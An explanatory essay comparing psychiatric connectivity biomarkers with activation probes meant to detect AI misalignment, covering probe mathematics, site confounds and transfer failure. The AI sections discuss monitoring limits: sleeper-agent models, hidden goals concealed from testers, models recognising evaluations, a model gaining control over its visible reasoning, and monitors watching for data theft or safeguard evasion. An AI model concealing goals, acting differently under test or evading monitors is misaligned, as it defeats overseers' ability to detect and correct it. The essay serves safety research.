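# Why activation-based detectors of AI misalignment may fail to transfer, and what psychiatric brain biomarkers teach about it

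## What brain-connectivity biomarkers and activation detectors measure

A connectivity biomarker predicts a psychiatric diagnosis, or a patient's response to treatment, from how strongly activity in pairs of brain regions is correlated. An activation detector, or probe, is a small classifier that predicts some property from a language model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. Psychiatric researchers wanted connectivity to supplement symptom-based diagnosis, while AI researchers want activations to reveal misalignment (aims or behaviour that a model's developers did not intend) when the model's output shows no sign of it.

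Researchers in both fields use much the same method: they collect cases with known labels, turn each case into a long list of numbers, and fit a rule that separates one label from the other. The rule usually does well on the cases used to fit it, but getting it to work on cases from elsewhere is harder, and in psychiatry this mostly failed. Komatsu, Watanabe and Fukuchi (2021) reviewed the field in *Psychiatric Neural Networks and Precision Therapeutics by Machine Learning* and found many reported brain differences but no imaging biomarker in practical use, chiefly because nobody had shown that the classifiers stayed accurate across populations and scanners.

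### The connectivity matrix

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks oxygen in the blood. When nerve cells become active, more oxygenated blood flows to them over the next few seconds, and the scanner detects the resulting change in magnetic signal. In a resting-state scan, the participant lies still without a task for perhaps five to fifteen minutes, often looking at a cross on a screen. Every second or two, the scanner takes a three-dimensional image of the brain made up of many thousands of small cubes called voxels. A ten-minute scan with one image every two seconds produces 300 images, so each voxel has a time series of 300 values.

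Researchers then align the images to correct for head movement, warp each brain onto a common template, and filter out as much of the signal from breathing and heartbeat as they can. They use an atlas to divide the template into regions and average the signal across the voxels in each region, which gives one time series per region.

The next step is to correlate every pair of regions. For regions i and j, with signals xᵢ(t) and xⱼ(t) and averages x̄ᵢ and x̄ⱼ, the correlation is

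rᵢⱼ = Σₜ (xᵢ(t) − x̄ᵢ)(xⱼ(t) − x̄ⱼ) / √[ Σₜ (xᵢ(t) − x̄ᵢ)² · Σₜ (xⱼ(t) − x̄ⱼ)² ]

The correlation runs from −1, when the two signals move in exactly opposite ways, to 1, when they move exactly together. Suppose a scan has four images, and one region has the values 1, 2, 3, 2 while another has 2, 3, 5, 2. The averages are 2 and 3, the deviations from them are (−1, 0, 1, 0) and (−1, 0, 2, −1), and the correlation is 3/√(2 × 6), or about 0.87.

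These correlations fill a square table, the connectivity matrix, with one row and one column for each region. The diagonal holds each region's correlation with itself, and every pair of different regions appears twice with the same value, so N regions give N(N − 1)/2 distinct correlations between regions. That is 4,950 for 100 regions and 79,800 for 400, so a finer atlas gives many more features for the same number of patients.

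Finally, researchers train a classifier on these numbers and each participant's diagnosis. Komatsu and colleagues found in their review that the most widely used method in psychiatry is the support vector machine, which places the boundary between two groups so that the gap is as wide as possible. Some classifiers give a weight to every connection, while others keep only a few. One autism classifier in the review uses 16 connections, selected using data from several Japanese sites.

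Two regions can correlate highly without nerve fibres joining them, because both may follow a third region or the participant may have moved. The matrix also reduces minutes of activity to one number per pair of regions, which discards the order of events.

### Activations and linear probes

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update from the vectors it receives and adds it to them:

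h(after layer ℓ) = h(before layer ℓ) + update(ℓ)

Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. An activation is the vector at one layer and token. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) studies probes on four models whose activations each contain between 3,584 and 5,120 numbers. One of them, Llama-3.1-8B, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation, so a 100-token prompt produces about 13 million numbers in the residual stream alone.

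The designer of a detector has to choose which of those numbers to use. Tsatsos averages the activations over the last eight tokens of the prompt and picks the layer that works best on the training data. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) uses a layer from the middle of the model and, in its simplest probe, averages the scores over all tokens. These choices determine what the detector measures, just as the atlas and the correlation step determine what a connectivity biomarker measures in fMRI.

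Activations can be measured much more precisely than brain activity. Functional MRI measures blood oxygen, which is a slow and noisy proxy for nerve cell activity, and two scans of the same person differ. Activations are the quantities the model computes with, and the same text in the same model produces the same activations, apart from small rounding differences. Measurement noise is part of why psychiatric biomarkers fail, but it can explain very little of why probes do.

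A linear probe turns an activation h into a single score:

s = w·h + b

Here w is a list of weights, one for each number in h, w·h is the sum of each number multiplied by its weight, and b is a constant. The probe assigns a case to the target class if its score is positive. The simplest way to find w is to take the difference of class means, w = μ₁ − μ₀, where μ₁ is the average of the activations for the positive cases and μ₀ is the average for the negative cases. Setting b = −w·(μ₁ + μ₀)/2 then puts the boundary halfway between the two averages.

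Logistic regression instead chooses the w and b that give the correct labels the highest probability. It converts each score into a probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), so a score of 0 becomes 0.5 and a score of 2 becomes 0.88, and it penalises confident mistakes heavily. Most versions also penalise large weights, which keeps the probe from relying too heavily on a few training cases.

Suppose activations had only two numbers. Three deceptive answers give (3, 1), (4, 3) and (5, 2), and three honest answers give (1, 1), (2, 0) and (0, 2). The means are (4, 2) and (1, 1), and their difference is w = (3, 1). The midpoint is (2.5, 1.5), so b = −(3 × 2.5 + 1 × 1.5) = −9. The deceptive answers score 1, 6 and 8 and the honest ones score −5, −3 and −7, so the probe separates the two groups. A new answer with the activation (3, 2) scores 9 + 2 − 9 = 2, which is above zero, so the probe flags it as deceptive.

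If that answer moves to (4, −1), it still scores 12 − 1 − 9 = 2. As Tsatsos points out, the probe's score changes only with movement along w. A model of width 4,096 has 4,095 independent directions at right angles to w, and its activations can change a good deal in those directions without affecting the score.

A support vector machine would also classify all six answers correctly, but it would choose the direction (1, 1) and the score h₁ + h₂ − 3. Logistic regression comes close to the same boundary when the penalty on large weights is very small. An answer at (0, 4) scores −5 on the difference-of-means probe and +1 on this one, so the two probes classify it differently. No training answer resembled it, so we can't tell from the training data which probe is right. Probes that classify every training case correctly can still disagree about a new one, and they can disagree in far more ways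 with 4,096 or 79,800 numbers per case than with two.

### Measures of performance

The table has nine invented answers with known labels and the score that a probe gave each.

| Answer | Truth | Score | Flagged at a threshold of 0 |
|---|---|---:|---|
| A | deceptive | 6 | yes |
| B | deceptive | 3 | yes |
| C | deceptive | 1 | yes |
| D | deceptive | −2 | no |
| E | honest | 2 | yes |
| F | honest | −1 | no |
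| G | honest | −3 | no |
| H | honest | −4 | no |
| I | honest | −6 | no |

The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the probe flags at its chosen threshold. The probe flags one honest answer in five, so its false positive rate is 20%. Balanced accuracy averages the share of positives caught and the share of negatives cleared. The probe catches three of four deceptive answers (75%) and clears four of five honest ones (80%), so its balanced accuracy is 77.5%. Ordinary accuracy can be high even for a useless detector. If only one answer in a hundred is deceptive, a detector that never flags anything is right 99% of the time, but its balanced accuracy is 50%.

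The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is the probability that a random positive case scores above a random negative one. It can be calculated without choosing a threshold, and 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. For example, four deceptive answers (A, B, C and D) and five honest ones make 20 pairs of one deceptive and one honest answer. If A and B each outscore all five honest answers, C outscores four and D outscores three, the deceptive answer scores higher in 17 of the 20 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.85.

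A detector's balanced accuracy can fall in a new setting even if its AUROC stays the same, so AUROC alone can't show that the detector transferred without loss. Suppose that on another model every score drops by 4. The order of the answers doesn't change, so AUROC stays at 0.85. But at the old threshold of 0, the probe now catches only answer A, and balanced accuracy falls to 62.5%.

A false positive rate also depends on which harmless cases are tested. Tsatsos trained probes to recognise harmful requests, then tested them on 1,319 benign prompts that sound harmful, taken from a public benchmark. The probes flagged between 29% and 42% of them. Ordinary traffic contains far fewer such prompts, so those figures do not predict the rate in everyday use. None of these measures gives the share of alarms that are genuine, because that share also depends on how rare the real cases are.

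### Inputs, acts and dispositions

Papers on activation detectors use words like "harmful" and "deceptive" for different kinds of targets. A detector may target a property of the input, such as whether a user has asked for something harmful, or a present act, such as a lie in the answer the model is writing. It may also target a disposition, which is a lasting tendency of the model, such as a hidden goal, that exists even when it doesn't show.

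Tsatsos trained the probes on XSTest, a set of prompts that pairs questions such as "How can I kill a Python process?" with questions such as "How can I kill a person?" The label is a property of the input because it depends only on the question, so a well-behaved model and a malicious one would receive the same labels. The probe relies on the model's ability to understand text, and its success is not evidence about the model's own aims.

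Lie detectors assess a model's conduct only in the answer it is giving. A model with no general tendency to deceive may write something false because a user asked it to play a swindler, and a model with a hidden goal may still answer a thousand cooking questions truthfully. Tsatsos also cites work by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) on "sleeper agents", models trained to behave normally until a trigger appears. A probe used the model's activations to distinguish prompts with the trigger from prompts without it. The model was a sleeper agent on every prompt, so this result does not show that the probe can detect the underlying disposition.

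Only a disposition corresponds to a psychiatric diagnosis. A person with recurrent depression still has the diagnosis on good days, and researchers scan patients at rest in the hope that the condition shows in brain activity even when nothing provokes a symptom. Similarly, a hidden goal may leave a trace in an AI model's activations while the model works on unrelated text. But it may not, because the disposition is stored in the model's weights, the fixed numbers set by training, while activations depend on both the weights and the text. If the text doesn't trigger the disposition, the activations may be almost the same as those of a model without it.

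The number of independent cases also depends on what the detector is meant to detect. A thousand prompts in one model provide a thousand labelled cases for a detector of harmful requests but only one for a detector of hidden goals, just as a thousand scans of one patient still come from one patient. A paper that reports thousands of examples may therefore have tested a detector of hidden goals or other dispositions on only a handful of models.

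Readings of individual acts can still be evidence about dispositions. If a model lies repeatedly across many settings without being told to, it is reasonable to infer a lasting tendency. This inference depends on testing the model in settings where the tendency would show, and a model that conceals its goal may behave well in exactly the settings its testers think of.

### What laboratories do with activation measurements

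Probes are attractive partly because they are cheap to run. The model computes its activations anyway, so the only extra cost is the probe itself. Kramár and colleagues note that using a second language model to check all traffic can double the cost of the service. Their best probes for detecting requests to help with cyberattacks were about as accurate as language models prompted to do the same job, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. This work informed the probes that Google now runs on Gemini.

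Activation detectors are also attractive because a model's output is becoming a poorer guide to misalignment. Developers have relied heavily on the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating evidence than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and that Astra has much more control over what it writes there. When testers gave instructions about the reasoning itself, such as to avoid certain words, Astra complied in 60.9% of chains between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says it is investigating alternatives, including activation monitoring.

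OpenAI already uses activation classifiers against misuse. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), it added them with GPT-5.6 to detect cyber abuse and kept them for Astra. If the activations suggest that the model may be about to produce harmful content, the system pauses the output to the user while a separate check examines the content. Generation resumes if the check finds no harm. A false alarm at the first stage causes a short delay, so OpenAI can tolerate many more false alarms than if each one ended the conversation.

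OpenAI also applies such classifiers to its own models' conduct. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system for training and evaluation runs in which activation classifiers run at every token the model produces. The classifiers pass possible problems to automated investigators, which look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. These are signs of misaligned acts in progress, so the system is more relevant to misalignment than a filter on user requests. OpenAI estimates that the whole system uses roughly 20% as much computation as the runs it monitors.

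Anthropic uses activations mainly to study its models before release. One technique is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks an activation into a small number of active "features", many of which researchers can name. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a set of notes on the Claude Mythos Preview model, Anthropic trained one on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model and found features for "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion", among others. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* recounts that the company also looked for internal patterns suggesting the model privately recognised a test, then suppressed them to see whether its behaviour changed. An intervention like this can show whether a pattern affects behaviour, which a correlation from a resting scan cannot.

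Anthropic measured this recognition of tests in Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed transcripts of automated audits, and a judge scored each from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or higher meant that the internal readouts tied awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% for the earlier Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the forum writer cheema (2026) objects that the system card gives little or no estimate of how far this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The objection matters because the 43% comes from a judge's verdicts rather than a probe with a known false positive rate.

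All these measurements concern a request, a passage of output or a transcript. OpenAI trains and tunes its activation classifiers separately for each model, because activation patterns differ between models. It can do this because harmful and harmless requests come already labelled and are easy to run through any new model. A new model cannot provide labelled examples of both the presence and absence of a hidden goal, because it either has the goal or lacks it, and nobody knows which. The developer has to build the detector on other models, or on copies deliberately altered to have a hidden goal, and then rely on it for the model in question. The detector therefore has to transfer to a case it was not built on, as a diagnostic biomarker has to transfer to a new patient.

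## What became of connectivity biomarkers in psychiatry

The first connectivity classifiers for depression seemed to transfer to new patients almost perfectly. Craddock, Holtzheimer and colleagues (2009) reported in a conference abstract, *Disease State Prediction from Resting State Functional Connectivity*, a classifier that distinguished depressed patients from healthy volunteers 100% of the time. Lord, Horn and colleagues (2012) later pointed out in *Changes in Community Structure of Resting State Functional Connectivity in Unipolar Depression* that the two groups were not closely matched for age. Connectivity changes as the brain matures, so age could account for part of the result.

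In *Identifying major depression using whole-brain functional connectivity* (2012), Zeng, Shen and colleagues scanned 24 depressed patients who had never taken medication and 29 healthy volunteers on the same scanner. They matched the two groups on age, sex, education and weight. An atlas of 116 regions gave 6,670 connections per person, and they kept only those that best separated the groups. They tested the classifier by fitting it to 52 participants and classifying the one left out, repeating this for all 53. It correctly classified all 24 patients and 26 of the 29 volunteers, an accuracy of 94.3%.

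Leaving out one participant tests a classifier on a new person, but not on a new scanner, clinic or way of recruiting patients. Zeng and colleagues also reported their results "with the best parameter setting". If they chose that setting by its test score, their 94.3% accuracy is somewhat too high. Lord and colleagues reported high accuracy with 22 patients and 22 volunteers, and called for validation in independent data.

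These results were typical of the period. *ADHD-200 Global Competition* (Brown, Sidhu and colleagues, 2012) reviewed twelve studies that had used fMRI to diagnose psychiatric illnesses. Their accuracies ranged from 68% to 89%, with a median of 86%, and the median sample size was 39. One group had reported 85% accuracy in diagnosing attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) with nine patients and eleven controls.

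### The ADHD-200 competition

*The ADHD-200 Consortium* (2012) describes a 2011 contest in which researchers on three continents pooled brain scans and invited anyone to build a classifier for ADHD. Eight sites contributed resting-state scans of 973 people aged 7 to 21, along with their age, sex, handedness and IQ. In March the organisers released data for 776 people with their diagnostic labels, 491 of them typically developing and 285 with ADHD. In July they released data for the other 197 without labels. Teams had to classify each of these people as typically developing, having inattentive ADHD, or having combined ADHD, which includes hyperactivity as well as inattention. A correct answer earned one point, and correctly identifying ADHD but giving the wrong type earned half a point.

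Twenty-one teams submitted entries. The most accurate imaging entry, from a Johns Hopkins University team, was 60.5% accurate. It correctly classified 94% of typically developing participants but detected ADHD in only 21% of those who had it, a balanced accuracy of 57.5% for distinguishing participants with ADHD from those without it. The average entry was 49.8% accurate. Accuracy averaged 54.1% for participants from sites in the training data and 40.2% for those from sites outside it.

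Whether 49.8% is a good score depends on what it is compared with. The organisers put chance at between 33% and 38.75% and concluded that the entries had beaten it "by a healthy margin". Brown and colleagues compared the entries with a rule that calls every participant healthy, which would have been right for 55.0% of the 171 participants whose diagnoses the organisers later released. The average entry did worse than this rule, and the best imaging entry did about five percentage points better.

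Brown and colleagues had entered the competition as the University of Alberta team. They tried many ways of using the scans, but none did as well as the participants' personal characteristics, so they submitted a logistic regression that used only age, sex, handedness, three IQ scores and scanning site. It scored 124 points out of 195, against 119 for Johns Hopkins, and its accuracy of 62.5% was the highest in the competition. The organisers still named Johns Hopkins the winner, because a model without imaging did not fit the intent of the rules.

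The two leading entries differed by only about four participants, so the result does not show that personal characteristics are reliably better than scans. But none of the other 20 teams did better with scans than Alberta did without them.

The characteristics were informative because the groups differed in more than their diagnosis. In the training data, 79% of participants with ADHD were male, compared with 53% of the others, and their average IQ was 106, compared with 114. The site was also informative, since Washington University in St. Louis had contributed 61 typically developing participants and nobody with ADHD. Brown and colleagues quote the neuroscientist Russell Poldrack's warning that if such variables predict the diagnosis, a successful imaging classifier may be detecting signs of them in the brain rather than signs of the disorder. For example, it may classify a boy as having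 ADHD partly because his scan has features more common in males.

Some of Brown and colleagues' own imaging classifiers used 200 connectivity features and diagnosed every participant in the training data correctly, but did no better than chance on held-out participants. Restricting the analysis to a single site did not help on average, so differences between scanners cannot fully explain the failure.

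They also defended imaging, pointing out that the three-way task was harder than the two-way tasks in earlier studies and that the participants were much more varied, as patients in ordinary clinics are. Other researchers argued that a brain difference can be real and biologically important without being large enough to diagnose anyone. This is a fair point about the biology of ADHD, but it does not make a diagnostic test more accurate.

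### Large studies of depression

Samples this large took longer to assemble for depression. In *Functional connectivity signatures of major depressive disorder*, Gallo, El-Gazzar and colleagues (2023) used two collections of resting-state scans, one of 2,338 people from 25 groups of participants in China and one of 1,039 people from 23 groups around the world. They trained support vector machines and a graph neural network, which treats brain regions as points in a network. Balanced accuracy averaged 61%, and the graph neural network did about as well as the support vector machines. When they trained a classifier on one collection and tested it on the other, accuracy fell to between 53% and 56%.

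The same methods predicted participants' sex with 73% to 81% accuracy, so the scans contained information about individuals that the classifiers could use. Gallo and colleagues suggest that depression was harder to detect because patients with the diagnosis differ so much from one another. The sex result is consistent with this explanation, but also with the possibility that depression has only a weak effect on resting connectivity in every patient.

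Winter, Blanke and colleagues (2024) report the most thorough search so far in *A Systematic Evaluation of Machine Learning-Based Biomarkers for Major Depressive Disorder*. Of their 1,801 participants, aged 18 to 65 and from the German cities of Münster and Marburg, 856 had current or past major depression and 945 were healthy. Both sites followed the same protocol, with matched scanner settings, and based each diagnosis on a structured clinical interview. This ruled out two common explanations for poor results, incompatible scanners and careless diagnosis.

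The data included structural scans, which show the size and shape of brain regions, and diffusion scans, which trace nerve fibres from the movement of water. They also included fMRI scans, taken at rest and during a task with emotional faces, and a polygenic risk score, which adds up many small genetic influences on depression. Winter and colleagues trained and tested 4 million models on these data, using six families of classifier with many settings for each. They divided the participants into ten groups and held out each group in turn for testing. Each time, they chose the settings by further splits within the other nine groups, so the test participants had no influence on the choice.

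Mean accuracy ranged from 48.1% to 62.0%; guessing would give about 50%. At 62%, a classifier would misclassify 76 people in a group of 100 patients and 100 healthy people. Because 62% is the best of many results, it is more likely to be slightly too high than too low.

The preprint that Winter and colleagues posted in 2023 reports 2.4 million models and the same range of accuracies. It also gives results for each kind of data:

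| Information given to the classifier | Best balanced accuracy |
|---|---:|
| Resting-state connectivity | 61.5% |
| Size of slow fluctuations in the resting signal, several models combined | 62.0% |
| All imaging types merged into one input | 57.2% |
| Majority vote of models trained on each imaging type | 61.1% |
| Polygenic risk score | 58.4% |
| Questionnaire on childhood maltreatment | 70.5% |
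| Questionnaire on social support | 70.6% |

Resting-state connectivity was the best single type of imaging data, and adding other types did not help. Either questionnaire, which took only a few minutes to fill in, was about nine points better than connectivity at predicting the diagnosis. Depressed people may remember their childhood or judge their friendships more negatively, so the questionnaires may partly measure the illness itself.

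Winter and colleagues then tested whether accuracy was low because the group was too mixed. They tried limiting the patients to those with acute symptoms or with repeated episodes, and limiting all participants to one sex or to ages 24 to 28, but accuracy never rose above 61.7%. Some of these subgroups were small, though, with only 297 patients in the one with repeated episodes, and a smaller sample makes it harder to train a good classifier. The results also held within each of the two cities and, for structural scans, in a separate sample of 1,198 people.

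Another possibility was that the diagnoses were unreliable. Two clinicians often disagree about whether the same person has major depression, and a classifier cannot fully match labels that are partly random. The preprint corrects for this by dividing the correlation between prediction and diagnosis by the square root of the diagnosis's reliability. With groups of nearly equal size, a balanced accuracy of 61.5% corresponds to a correlation of about 2 × 0.615 − 1 = 0.23. With the lowest published estimate of reliability, 0.28, the corrected correlation is 0.23/√0.28 ≈ 0.43, which corresponds to a balanced accuracy of about 72%.

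That is a real improvement, but Winter and colleagues judged the result still too low to be useful for individual patients. The estimate is also probably too high, because structured interviews should be more reliable than the 0.28 it assumes. But the formula only rescores existing predictions. A classifier trained on better diagnoses might learn a better rule, and we can't tell from this calculation how much better.

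The classifiers more often recognised patients who had more severe symptoms, had been in hospital more times or took more psychiatric medication. More severe illness may affect the brain more clearly. But sicker patients also tend to take more drugs, so the classifiers may have been partly detecting the treatment.

### Clinical status in 2025 and 2026

Doctors still diagnose psychiatric disorders from symptoms, and no brain-imaging biomarker is in routine diagnostic use. In *Candidate biomarkers in psychiatric disorders*, Abi-Dargham and colleagues (2023) reviewed the most promising markers for autism, schizophrenia, depression and several other disorders. They found that 50 years of heavy investment had produced many candidates, but the field still lacked robust, reliable and valid ones. They traced the problem to validation, the stage between finding a candidate and showing that it works.

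The American Psychiatric Association (APA) now wants to accommodate biomarkers in its Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders (DSM), the standard handbook of psychiatric diagnosis in the United States. *APA Releases Roadmap for the Future of the DSM* (2026) proposes a four-part assessment, with one part covering biomarkers and other biological factors. According to Psychiatric Times (2026), the candidate biomarkers include patterns of brain activity in fMRI that define types of depression.

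This is a plan for future evidence and does not mean that such tests are ready. *The Future of DSM* (Cuthbert, Ajilore and colleagues, 2026) sets out the association's thinking on biomarkers. Markers such as brain activity patterns could make diagnosis more precise but are not validated for routine use, according to a summary of the paper in Becker's Behavioral Health (*APA explores biomarkers’ potential to reshape mental health diagnosis*). A member of the DSM committee until August 2026 wrote in Nautilus that understanding of the biology is "still slowly evolving" (*I’m Part of the Team Writing the Next Bible of Psychiatry*).

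Many researchers who still expect imaging to succeed want larger samples. Winter and colleagues themselves suggest combining patient data with scans of tens of thousands of healthy people, so that models can learn normal variation before they learn about depression. Reported accuracy has fallen as samples have grown, from 94.3% with 53 people to about 61% with more than 3,000. This mostly shows that the early figures were too high, and doesn't establish how well a classifier trained on 50,000 people could do. Population-wide research on links between brain scans and behaviour also suggests that samples may need to be in the thousands.

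Others hope for better models. None of Winter and colleagues' 4 million models used deep learning, so their results do not rule it out. But Gallo and colleagues did test it and gained almost nothing. Winter and colleagues also cite evidence that simple linear models perform about as well as deep learning on brain scans until samples exceed 10,000 people. The hope for better models therefore depends largely on getting more data.

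A third proposal is to predict who will respond to a treatment instead of predicting the diagnosis. More than half of patients with major depression do not respond to their first antidepressant, so even a moderately accurate prediction could spare some of them weeks on the wrong drug. This approach would also avoid assuming that everyone with the diagnosis has the same illness, although researchers dispute whether scans can identify distinct types of depression. It is not yet in clinical use either. Ntam, Huebner and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning approaches in the therapeutic outcome prediction in major depressive disorder*, reviewed studies from 2016 to 2024 and wrote that there was not yet enough evidence that such systems could work in clinical settings.

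Some connectivity biomarkers have partly succeeded. TherapyToronto's *Study identifies new brain network signature of major depression* describes a set of connections that identified depression with 70% accuracy in 521 people scanned at other institutions. That is well above chance, so these biomarkers don't always fail on new scanners, but it is too inaccurate to diagnose a patient.

The evidence suggests several causes of failure. One is that classifiers learn to recognize the scanning site, or the person's age and sex, when these correlate with the diagnosis. Researchers disagree about how much the site contributes. Gallo and colleagues found that removing site effects made little difference, whereas in *Multi-site benchmark classification of major depressive disorder* (2024) it cut balanced accuracy from about 62% to about 52%. Another cause is the combination of small samples, thousands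 of features and freedom to choose among analyses. Patients and clinics also differ between the study and the place where the classifier is used. A single diagnosis may cover several different conditions, and clinicians may disagree about who has it. Finally, nearly half the people in these studies were patients. The proportion would be far lower in screening, so a larger share of positive results would be false alarms. Several of these causes can affect the same classifier, and they can't be identified from its accuracy alone.

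## When the place of data collection predicts the label

Two hospitals that scan the same person will get somewhat different connectivity matrices. A site effect is a difference that comes from where or how the data were collected rather than from the condition under study. *Site effects how-to and when* (Bayer, Thompson and colleagues, 2022) lists many causes. Some are technical, such as the scanner's manufacturer, the strength of its magnet, the head coil and the voxel size. In functional scans, the length of the scan, the instructions and the way staff position the head can also matter. The people scanned also differ, because each site recruits from its own population and sets its own criteria for patients and healthy volunteers.

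*Harmonization of resting-state functional MRI data across multiple imaging sites* (Yamashita, Yahata and colleagues, 2019) compared nine Japanese sites and found that 11,888 of 35,778 connections between brain regions, about a third, differed significantly between sites. The mix of patients also differed between sites. All 49 participants with autism came from one university, and most sites had no patients with schizophrenia.

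### How a classifier learns the site

Suppose hospital A contributes 90 depressed patients and 10 healthy volunteers to a study, while hospital B contributes 10 patients and 90 volunteers. Depression doesn't affect the correlation between activity in two brain regions, but A's scanner measures that correlation as about 0.5 for everyone and B's measures it as about 0.3. A classifier that labels anyone above 0.4 as depressed will be right about 90 of the 100 patients and 90 of the 100 volunteers, so its balanced accuracy is 90%. Cross-validation that holds out random participants won't reveal that the classifier is distinguishing hospitals rather than detecting depression, because those participants come from the same two hospitals.

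Hospital C then tests the classifier on 50 patients and 50 volunteers. The scanner there gives about 0.45 for everyone, so the classifier labels all 100 people depressed and its balanced accuracy falls to 50%. The classifier was no better within hospital A or B alone, because it labeled everyone at A depressed and everyone at B healthy.

This mistake is easy to make with real scans. *Image-encoded biological and non-biological variables may be used as shortcuts* describes models that identified which of 41 sites a structural scan came from, even after simple corrections to image brightness. It warns that a disease classifier trained on such data could be "a secret site classifier".

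*Predicting alcohol dependence from multi‐site brain structural measures* (Hahn, Mackey and colleagues, 2020) shows how much a result can be distorted when the collection site predicts the diagnosis. The study began with five sites that each had both alcohol-dependent patients and controls. Logistic regression reached an AUROC of 0.72 when tested on held-out random participants and 0.64 when tested on held-out sites. After three sites with only patients were added, the AUROC rose to 0.91 for random participants but fell to 0.56 for held-out sites. The held-out-site figures average only five sites and vary widely among them, but the gap between the two tests is far too large to be due to sampling chance.

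Hahn and colleagues also reduced the problem. They searched for brain measures that predicted dependence at held-out sites and kept four of the original 150. A classifier using only those four reached an AUROC of 0.77 at three entirely new sites, compared with 0.70 for one using all 150.

### What ComBat removes

Another remedy is harmonisation, the statistical removal of site effects before training. A common tool for this is ComBat, which came from research on gene expression. For a single connection, it models each participant's measurement as

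y = α + Xβ + γ(site) + δ(site)ε

Here α is the overall average, X contains characteristics whose effects the researcher wants to preserve, such as age or diagnosis, and β gives those effects. The term γ(site) is how much a site raises or lowers everyone's measurement. The remaining variation between individuals is ε, and δ(site) is the factor by which a site scales that variation.

ComBat estimates these quantities and then undoes the shift and the stretch. *Mitigating site effects in covariance for machine learning in neuroimaging data* gives the corrected value as

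y(corrected) = (y − α − Xβ − γ(site)) / δ(site) + α + Xβ

Suppose the overall average is 0.40, and one site adds 0.10 and doubles the spread. If X is empty, a participant's value of 0.60 at that site is corrected to (0.60 − 0.40 − 0.10)/2 + 0.40 = 0.45.

Estimates of a site's shift and spread are unreliable when the site is small, so ComBat pools information across all the connections and pulls extreme estimates towards the typical one. *ComBat Harmonization With and Without Empirical Bayes Estimation for Resting-State Functional Connectivity* tested ComBat with and without this pooling on 144 adolescents with mild brain injuries at six sites. Standard ComBat left low-to-medium site effects, while the version without pooling left only low ones but altered the data more at the smaller sites. ComBat also corrects each connection separately, so sites can still differ in how connections vary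 together. Bayer and colleagues describe an extension, CovBat, that also corrects for this.

None of these versions can help when site and diagnosis coincide. Suppose hospital A scans only patients, with an average of 0.5, and hospital B scans only volunteers, with an average of 0.3. If β is the effect of depression, then

α + β + γ(A) = 0.5 and α + γ(B) = 0.3

Subtracting one from the other gives β + γ(A) − γ(B) = 0.2. Depression could account for all, some or none of the 0.2, with the scanners accounting for the rest. Scanning more people at the same two hospitals would not separate the two effects. If the researcher leaves diagnosis out of X, ComBat attributes the whole difference to the site and removes it, along with any real effect of depression.

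Soneson, Gerster and Delorenzi (2014), in *Batch Effect Confounding Leads to Strong Bias in Performance Estimates*, simulated this problem with gene-expression data. They created two groups with no real difference and split the samples into two batches, the laboratory equivalent of sites. When each batch contained only one group, cross-validation gave an error rate of 0%, but the error rate on independent data was about 50%.

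They then applied ComBat. When group and batch overlapped heavily but not completely, they included the group in X, so ComBat preserved part of the batch difference and cross-validation remained too optimistic. When the overlap was complete, they had to leave the group out, and cross-validation results were often worse than chance. ComBat had made the two groups' averages equal across the whole dataset, so any gene that was higher in one group in the training part had to be lower in that group in the held-out part. In other simulations, with real group differences and only mild overlap, ComBat produced better classifiers. It is therefore reasonable to use when every site has both patients and controls.

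A new clinic also has its own shift, which nobody can estimate without data from that clinic. *Enhancing Multi-Center Generalization of Machine Learning-Based Depression Diagnosis From Resting-State fMRI* reports that the most effective correction for an independent site used data from some of that site's healthy participants. A clinic would therefore have to scan people it already knew to be healthy before using such a classifier.

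### The travelling-subject design

Yamashita and colleagues separated scanner effects from recruitment effects by scanning the same nine healthy men, aged 24 to 32, at each of 12 sites, in 411 sessions overall. Because the people were the same, any consistent difference between sites had to come from the measurement. The researchers then fitted one model to these scans and to data from a larger study of patients and volunteers. They modelled each connection as the sum of an average, a measurement effect for the site, a recruitment effect for the site, a disorder effect, an effect for each of the nine men, and noise.

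They summarised each effect by its standard deviation across all 35,778 connections, so a larger number means that the effect changes connectivity more.

| Source of the difference | Standard deviation |
|---|---:|
| Individual traveller | 0.066 |
| Scanner and protocol | 0.041 |
| Schizophrenia | 0.038 |
| Depression | 0.033 |
| Autism | 0.030 |
| Recruitment of healthy volunteers | 0.027 |
| Recruitment of patients with schizophrenia | 0.022 |
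| Recruitment of patients with depression | 0.021 |

Scanners and protocols affected measured connectivity more than depression did. The most important technical factor was the phase-encoding direction, which determines the direction in which the image is distorted, followed by the scanner's manufacturer.

A large site effect need not mislead a classifier if the site and the disorder affect different brain connections. Yamashita and colleagues therefore correlated the pattern of each site's measurement effect with the pattern of each disorder. The correlations averaged 0.13 in magnitude and reached 0.31 for depression at one site. This overlap is modest, but it means a classifier trained to detect depression can also respond partly to the scanner.

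The recruitment effects were smaller and may be harder to remove. If every site drew at random from one population, these effects would shrink towards zero as each site scanned more people. A model in which each site draws from a different subpopulation fitted the data better, so a study would need more sites, not just more participants. This conclusion rests on data from healthy volunteers at only six sites.

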